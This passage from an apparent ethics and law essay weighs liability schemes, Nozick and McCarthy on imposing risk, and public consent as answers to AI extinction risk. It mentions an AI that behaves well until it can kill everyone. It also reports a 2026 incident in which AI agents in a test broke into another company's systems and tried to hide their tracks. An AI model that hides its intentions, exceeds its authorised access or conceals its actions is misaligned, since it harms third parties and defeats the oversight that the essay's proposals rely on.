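Weil's and Hanson's proposals both depend on an AI system failing in a small way before it fails completely. But a system clever enough to kill everyone might also have the sense to behave well until it could. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that his scheme gives companies too little reason to reduce this kind of risk. Trout's objections to the scheme include the difficulty of finding related smaller harms.

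Weil replies that companies only have to expect near misses. If they believe that a dangerous system will probably do something they can be sued for before it causes extinction, they will take care, and perhaps no court will ever have to award the damages. He also thinks that even if a particular system would fail without warning, a slightly different version might not, and the developer can't be sure in advance which one it has built. This answer is reasonable for a company that doesn't understand its own systems, but weaker for one with good evidence that its system would hide its faults. Trout's fee doesn't depend on near misses, which seems to me its greatest advantage over the other two.

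### Hiding the warnings

A company that fears punitive damages might try to prevent near misses without making extinction any less likely. It could train its systems to avoid the small deceptions that lead to lawsuits but leave the cause of those deceptions in place. In an online comment, Weil agreed that this could happen.

His formula removes much of the incentive. If the company reduces the number of sick participants from 100 to 10 but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, each of the 10 receives $200 million and the total is still $2 billion. The company can lower that total only by reducing N. But if it prevented every injury, there would be no plaintiffs and it would pay nothing, even if the risk of extinction were unchanged.

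Ramakrishnan warns that a developer may prefer not to look for dangers in its system, because thorough testing may produce documents that a plaintiff can later use to prove the company knew about them. The developer might even release a model for anyone to download because, without records of who used it, victims would find it harder to show that this model caused their injuries. Weil partly addresses deliberate ignorance by basing N on what the company knew or reasonably should have known, but that helps only if a plaintiff can show what proper testing would have found.

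Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability is the wrong rule for very large harms. It would bankrupt a developer however careful it had been, whereas under a negligence rule a developer that takes enough care may owe nothing, so comprehensive safety measures could save it from bankruptcy. This is a good argument about a $200 billion accident, but after extinction there would be no court to decide whether the developer was careful. He concludes that lawsuits can't replace regulation, and that government or independent experts should check developers' work in advance.

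### Constitutional limits

Most American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a developer may create a serious risk without either. Due process also limits the size of these awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few awards far above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. At nine to one, the hundred participants would receive $90 million between them, less than a twentieth of the expected cost of the catastrophe.

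In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly everyone a catastrophe would harm is outside it. If a jury in the test case could count only the danger to the plaintiffs, an American plaintiff would receive about $14,200 for the risk instead of $190 billion.

Weil replies that punitive damages exist mainly because compensation alone sometimes deters too little, which can happen even when a company acted without malice. He doesn't expect courts to accept this argument. State legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and a clear statute would warn companies in advance, which might satisfy part of the constitutional concern. But he acknowledges that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue. He hopes that if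 politicians ever seriously consider banning advanced AI, making developers pay for the risks they create will look moderate by comparison.

### Guessing the probability

The jury in the clinical trial somehow has to arrive at the 0.2% figure. Trout expects such estimates to vary widely between courts and to leave out much of what experts know. He adds that a company facing them may find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research.

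Weil answers that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a regulator has to make one earlier than a jury does, with less information. By the time of a trial, a particular system has failed in a particular way. Expert witnesses could estimate, for each route to catastrophe, whether the system was capable of taking it and how likely it was to do so. Individual juries needn't be accurate as long as their errors balance out. If the correct award is $2 billion, and half of juries would say $1 billion and half $3 billion, the company still expects to pay $2 billion.

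This works only while the company can pay the larger awards. If it can pay at most $2.5 billion, its expected payment falls to $1.75 billion, and the more the juries disagree, the less it expects to pay. In the test case, the correct award is already far more than the company could pay, so it would pay less if a jury guessed too low but no more if a jury guessed too high.

### Windfalls

Each participant in the clinical trial receives $100,000 for being ill and another $20 million for the catastrophic risk. The participants bore a tiny part of that risk, but the other people the company endangered receive nothing.

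Weil sees deterrence as the purpose of punitive damages and compensation as a welcome by-product, so he doesn't need the plaintiffs to deserve the money. He suggests that legislation could send part of it to an AI safety fund. Similarly, Hanson added to his proposal in 2024 that most of the extra money should go to a much more diffuse recipient than the people harmed. The plaintiffs would still need a large enough share to make a lawsuit worthwhile, because the scheme depends on somebody suing.

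### The law in 2026

Weil's scheme is still a proposal. Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk where he would present the same combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages, and Ramakrishnan lists a revised version of Weil's article as due for publication in 2027.

American courts have begun to hear claims about AI, but only for deaths and injuries on an ordinary scale. Ramakrishnan discusses the case brought over Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allegedly after OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI says it tested the system thoroughly. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had defended itself by claiming that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. This somewhat supports his view that negligence law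 can deal with AI better than Weil expects.

California and New York have passed laws that require developers to adopt safety protocols against catastrophes. Tran (2026) describes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* how the EU revised its general rules on defective products but never adopted its proposed AI Liability Directive. Tran points out that national rules are a poor fit for AI systems that companies build in one country and use in many others. Weil likewise worries that a developer could move to a country with weaker rules, and that a foreign company with no assets in the United States could ignore an American judgment.

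Something close to the near miss that Weil and Hanson had imagined happened in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, about 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and tried to cover their tracks. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. The group wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers and make the company change how it develops AI. It says the incident harmed it by forcing it to spend resources informing regulators and the public. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

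No victim is seeking damages in this first lawsuit over the break-in. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico, says that the group suing doesn't claim the agents attacked it, and that Hugging Face has not sued. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight. He had instead asked OpenAI for the records of what the agents did and $100 million in computing resources. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* stressed that neither request was a lawsuit.

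The Hugging Face case shows how much Weil's scheme depends on the victim going to trial, though a supporter of Weil could say that the company might have sued if punitive damages had been available. A company may not want a long dispute with an important firm in its industry, or it may settle privately. Either way, no jury would estimate what else the agents might have done. Trout's agency could charge for the risk without waiting for anyone to complain.

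### Paying without compensating

If one of these schemes led the company in the test case to reduce the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, expected deaths would fall from 8 million to 8,000. Most people would probably prefer that reduction to a payment that makes up for a thousandth of what they might lose. If answering for extinction means dealing adequately with the danger, such a scheme is a serious counterexample to premise 4 of the missing-recipient argument, that compensation is required.

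Charging the developer still wouldn't compensate the people who died if the project went wrong. Damages after a near miss go mainly to a few plaintiffs, and Trout's fee goes to the state, which couldn't pay the victims of extinction any more than the developer could. For nearly everyone else, P would equal H. If the state divided a $19 trillion fee equally among everyone on Earth before the project began, each person would receive about $2,400. The fee would then be an advance payment of the kind Soares proposed. The developer would pay the same amount, but people would be compensated a little. Spending the fee on safety research instead might save more lives. This would resemble the good that Karhu thinks wrongdoers owe the world when they can't repay their victims, except that Karhu's duty begins only after the harm.

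A driver who pays a speeding fine answers for having endangered people, even if he hit no one. After a near miss, a developer could likewise answer to the people it endangered, because they would still be alive and a court could make it explain what it had done and pay for the risk it took. A developer that pays Trout's fee and then kills everyone is like a driver who pays his speeding fine before setting out and then runs someone over. The fee may have made him drive less, but he hasn't answered to the person he hit.

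## Whether a risk that cannot be compensated must be forbidden

To conclude that a company must not risk killing people because it can't make up for killing them, we need a further premise, that nobody may impose a risk of harm unless they could fully compensate the victims. The project in the test case would break this rule, since an advance payment covers about a thousandth of what each victim would lose, but so would a great many things that people do every day.

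### Nozick on crossing boundaries

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) pictures a person's rights as a boundary around her. Someone who hits her or takes her property without her consent crosses it. Nozick asks whether a society should forbid all such crossings or allow them as long as the victim receives full compensation.

Allowing people to act first and compensate later would divide the gains unfairly. Suppose a builder would pay up to $1,000 to store bricks in his neighbour's garden, and she would accept $200. If they negotiated, they would probably settle on a price in between. If he may dump the bricks first and compensate her later, he owes her only $200 and keeps the whole gain.

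Allowing people to injure others as long as they pay compensation would make people afraid. In one of Nozick's examples, a man hears that someone broke an arm and collected $2,000, and he thinks the money well worth the injury. But if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promised him $2,000 if it happened, he would spend the month jumping at noises. The stranger could pay extra for the fear, but people who were never attacked would also be afraid because such attacks were allowed, and no particular attacker would owe them anything.

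Some injuries cannot be compensated, so a rule that allows harm only if compensation is paid in effect forbids them. This is the simplest argument for forbidding an act because its harm cannot be compensated. It is plausible for an act that is certain to kill, but Nozick is much less sure that it holds for acts that only might kill.

He also objects to forbidding every crossing. Under such a ban, people would risk punishment for accidents no matter how careful they were, and society would lose some very useful activities merely because nobody could find the affected people and ask them first.

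### Where to draw the line

One way to limit risk is to multiply a harm's size by its probability and forbid any act for which the result is too high. In John Locke's natural rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the limit can't be higher than a penny. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million, and at that value a risk of death reaches the limit at about 1 in 1.4 billion. Driving past someone could easily impose a greater risk. Nozick finds it hard to imagine a principled way to decide, within this tradition, which risks are too great.

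He considers three rules for a risky act, which work differently for different harms.

| Rule | Broken arm | Death on the road | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the act | Prevents many useful activities | Ends driving | Stops the project |
| Allow it if the people actually harmed are compensated | Works if the driver can pay | The estate can collect, but the victim can't | Nobody can collect |
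| Allow it if everyone exposed to the risk is compensated | Works, but costs a lot to run | Pays people while they are alive | Pays people while they are alive |

Nozick suggests that paying everyone exposed to a fatal risk might be the next best thing to compensating the dead. He also describes how a victim could benefit from a payment owed to her estate by selling the right to it, while she is alive, to a company that buys many such rights. If her estate would receive $10 million and her risk of death is 1 in 1,000, the right is worth up to $10,000. He admits that this wouldn't fully compensate anyone who died. It wouldn't work at all for a shared risk of extinction, because the buyer would die too and could never collect.

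### Railton's criticism and McCarthy's reply

Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argues that Lockean theories may be both too strict, in the case of pollution, and too lenient. According to Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2018), a blog that published a reply to Railton, he argues that Lockean rights forbid even boundary crossings that nobody could have foreseen. David Sobel, in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, warns that such rights could forbid any fire unless everyone it might affect agreed to it.

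The more worrying fault in the test case is that the theories may be too lenient about risks that never lead to damage. The project has a 999-in-1,000 chance of harming nobody. If it did harm nobody, there would be nothing wrong with it under a theory that counts only actual damage, even though the company had risked 8 billion lives.

McCarthy (1997) replies in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* that people do have a right not to have others impose risks on them, but that this right isn't absolute. A man who will die without a drug may take some from a neighbour who is away on holiday, as long as she doesn't need it to survive, but he still infringes her right and must compensate her. Likewise, someone may impose a risk if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on those who bear it. McCarthy measures this burden by multiplying the harm by its probability. An ordinary drive therefore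 needs little justification, while speeding needs a stronger one, such as a critically injured passenger.

McCarthy thinks a person who imposes a risk owes compensation for the risk itself. They can pay the other person directly or guarantee full compensation if the harm occurs. The guarantee leaves the other person no worse off whatever happens. McCarthy usually prefers it because, for a 1-in-10,000 risk, direct payments would be due 10,000 times as often as payments under the guarantee, and someone would have to work out the probability.

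A guarantee of full compensation is worth little when the harm is death. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta discuss McCarthy's example of Jones, a hospital visitor whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation, slightly raising her chance of a lethal cancer. If a court waits to see whether she falls ill, no award is likely to be enough. A payment now could match what she would have accepted beforehand to bear the risk. Nobody could honour a guarantee after extinction, so McCarthy's theory leaves only direct payment for the risk, which is much the same as Soares's apocalypse insurance.

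But McCarthy doesn't think payment decides whether an act is permissible. The man who needs the drug may take it before he has paid, and exposing someone to heavy radiation without her consent is normally wrong even if the scientists pay her. Whether the company may go ahead depends on how much good the project does compared with the burden, and McCarthy leaves open whether some burdens are too great for any benefit to justify.

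McCarthy also suspects that people don't take small risks to large numbers of people seriously enough. In his example, a man wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. If he dumps it in a river, a million people each face a 1-in-a-million risk, and the expected death toll is one. A rule against high individual risks might forbid dumping it in the pond but allow dumping it in the river. McCarthy thinks that if the first is wrong, the second is too, and that the natural explanation is that the rights of a million people combine into a stronger objection. He admits that nobody has a full theory of how rights combine. If they do combine, the objection to the test case is very strong, since it exposes 8,000 times as many people as the river example to a risk 1,000 times as high.

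Holm (2016) argues in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* that setting a threshold and requiring compensation for every infringement of a right against risk both face serious practical problems. He thinks the worry that such a right would forbid almost everything seems fatal to the right unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

### Ordinary activities that kill

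Roads, aircraft and construction kill people, who cannot then be compensated. Even making toast carries a tiny risk of a fire that kills a neighbour. Few people would ban any of these activities, so the premise that nobody may risk a harm that cannot be compensated is too strong.

Someone could limit the premise to serious risks, but the risk in the test case about equals an American's risk of dying on the roads over eight or nine years. Although the road risk comes from thousands of separate journeys, a government that allows driving makes a single decision, knowing that many people will die as a result.

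A weaker premise would require only that victims receive some compensation. Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) discusses Yunmeng Cai's version, which permits people to impose a risk only if its victims are guaranteed compensation that reasonably reduces the harm to them. Endörfer agrees that permitting risky social activities requires something like this, but he thinks ex ante contractualism often can't explain why. Drivers can meet the requirement for most injuries by buying insurance, but they can't compensate the people they kill, so the principle would either forbid driving or need an exception for death. That exception would also cover extinction, unless extinction differed from other deaths in some relevant way.

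Broome gives a more general reason to reject the inference that a risk must be forbidden if it cannot be compensated. A project that passes the compensation test is good, provided the winners actually compensate the losers. But a project that fails harms some people and helps others, and a test designed to recognise changes that harm nobody can't be used to judge whether such a project is an improvement overall. Broome sees no reason to believe that every good project must leave the winners able to compensate the losers.

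Broome also considers how a utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, might deal with the infinite payment that a dying person would demand. Once the utilitarian allows for how little each dollar adds to the dying person's welfare, the loss may be finite, and other people's gains could outweigh it. Broome doesn't endorse this way of adding up welfare, but it shows how someone could judge a project whose harm no payment can make up for.

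A failed test doesn't help the company either, which still has to defend the risk in some other way.

### What might set extinction apart

Imagine an island of 1,000 people who have no relatives anywhere else. A dam would protect them from floods and supply their electricity, but it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of bursting and drowning them all. If that happened, no one would be left to receive compensation, even on behalf of the dead. Most people would probably still let the islanders build the dam, especially if they had all voted for it. So the lack of anyone to compensate doesn't seem to be enough on its own to justify a ban.

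After human extinction, nobody could bury the victims, sue on their behalf or demand an explanation. But the lack of a recipient distinguishes extinction from other deaths less than it seems to, because money paid to a family after a road death doesn't compensate the person who died either.

Losing the chance to correct a mistake is a separate reason for a ban. When an aircraft crashes, investigators look for the fault and airlines can fix it, so later passengers are safer. If the island's dam burst, engineers elsewhere could build better ones. Nobody would be left to improve anything after extinction. A developer could learn from near misses, but only if its system fails in a small way first.

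People can also accept ordinary risks because gains and losses balance out over many cases. The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, since each gains the freedom to drive or build in return. Nozick, discussing this suggestion, points out that a child killed by such a risk never gets the benefit. The test case is even less fair, because hardly anyone outside the company gets to impose a comparable risk on its owners.

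Part of the problem is the missing recipient. Insurance moves money from people who escape harm to people who don't, and extinction leaves no one to pay or be paid. Repeating the risk creates a separate problem. If companies ran one project like the test case every month, humanity's chance of surviving would fall below half in about 58 years, and good results from earlier projects couldn't make up for one that caused extinction.

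The scale of the loss is a separate reason, and perhaps the weightiest. Almost everyone would want to forbid the project with independent risks unless it did enormous good, even though most people would survive it. If 8 million expected deaths are enough to forbid that project, they count just as heavily against the one with a shared risk, which could also prevent everything humanity might do later.

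### Consent instead of compensation

Nozick writes that "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings", so a company that has consent may not need to compensate anyone. Locke would have disagreed in this case, because he thought that people have no right to kill themselves and so can't give others permission to kill them. Nozick thinks people can permit anything to be done to them unless they have an obligation to someone else not to allow it.

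Even on Nozick's view, each person can consent to a risk only for herself. If everyone except one woman agreed to the project, the company would still be imposing the risk on her without permission. Unanimous consent would solve this, but it is as unattainable here as it was for apocalypse insurance.

Hypothetical consent is easier to claim, because the company only has to argue that people would agree if asked. This is reasonable when asking is impossible, as with an unconscious patient. Nozick allows some boundary crossings without prior consent when identifying or reaching the people affected would be impossible or very expensive, but he excludes cases where the only obstacle is that they refuse. The company knows exactly who is in danger, and a worldwide survey would cost little compared with the $19 trillion bill for the risk. If many people refused, the company could hardly keep claiming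 that they would have agreed.

McCarthy similarly argues that if a risk is justified by the good it does, the person imposing it should normally ask first, unless asking would be unduly onerous, but needn't obtain agreement. His view would require the company to consult the public without giving each person a veto.

Political institutions usually settle such questions by majority. Governments set speed limits and license airlines without asking every citizen, and people who lose the vote can campaign to change the rules later. A vote that led to extinction couldn't be reversed. A national parliament would also represent only a few of the people in danger. If Congress approved the test case, the roughly 96% of humanity who aren't American would have had no vote.

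On 22 October 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in" (full text in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* put the number of signatories at over 50,000.

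The statement doesn't mention compensation, and it requires more than consent: the public must strongly support taking the gamble, and scientists must also agree that it is safe. But the text doesn't set a figure for "strong" support or specify whether the public means one country or the whole world. Signatories also differ on whether the demand is a ban. One called it a global ban in Asia Times, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

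A poll of Americans released with the statement found that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Hardin also quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure apparently includes everyone except the 5% who supported the present unregulated development. Someone could want strict regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first, so the poll doesn't show that 95% oppose a race.

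### When an unpaid risk might be justified

The case for going ahead is clearest when refusing is also dangerous. Suppose an engineered virus has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone, and only the company's system could stop it. Running the project would lower the risk of extinction to 1 in 1,000, and expected deaths from 80 million to 8 million. The company couldn't fully compensate anyone its system killed, but forbidding the project for that reason would leave everyone in greater danger.

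Broome's case of a project that kills one person but spares millions great suffering suggests that large benefits can justify some risk even without such a threat. Jones and Bostrom model a similar trade-off for AI, and in both models risks far above 1 in 1,000 can be worth taking when the benefits include much longer lives. On McCarthy's view, these benefits, if large enough, could also justify imposing the risk on people who hadn't agreed to it.

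But the benefits have to depend on taking the risk. Smith could have disposed of his chemical safely at greater expense, so his only excuse for using the pond or river was the money he saved. If the company in the test case could reduce its risk to 1 in a million by working for another two years, the only benefit it could cite for going ahead now would be what people gain from having the system two years sooner.

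That gain might still be very large. Removing nearly all of the risk would prevent about 8 million expected deaths, which is how many people die in 47 days at Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. If the system could prevent all of those daily deaths, a two-year wait would lose many more lives than it saved. If it could prevent one in a hundred, the lives lost would equal the lives saved only after almost 13 years, so the two-year wait would be worth it. This calculation leaves out future generations and assumes that failing to save a patient is no different from killing her, which many people reject.

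A ban could also leave people uncompensated. Nozick asks whether society owes something to an epileptic it bans from driving, since he might never have hurt anyone and now has to pay for taxis. He doesn't think the neighbours of a factory owe its owner anything for making him stop a dangerous process, and the company in the test case is much more like the factory owner. A patient who might have been cured without the ban has a better claim than the company. The government could pay for her care while she is alive, but if she dies waiting for a cure, it can't compensate her for the years she might have had.
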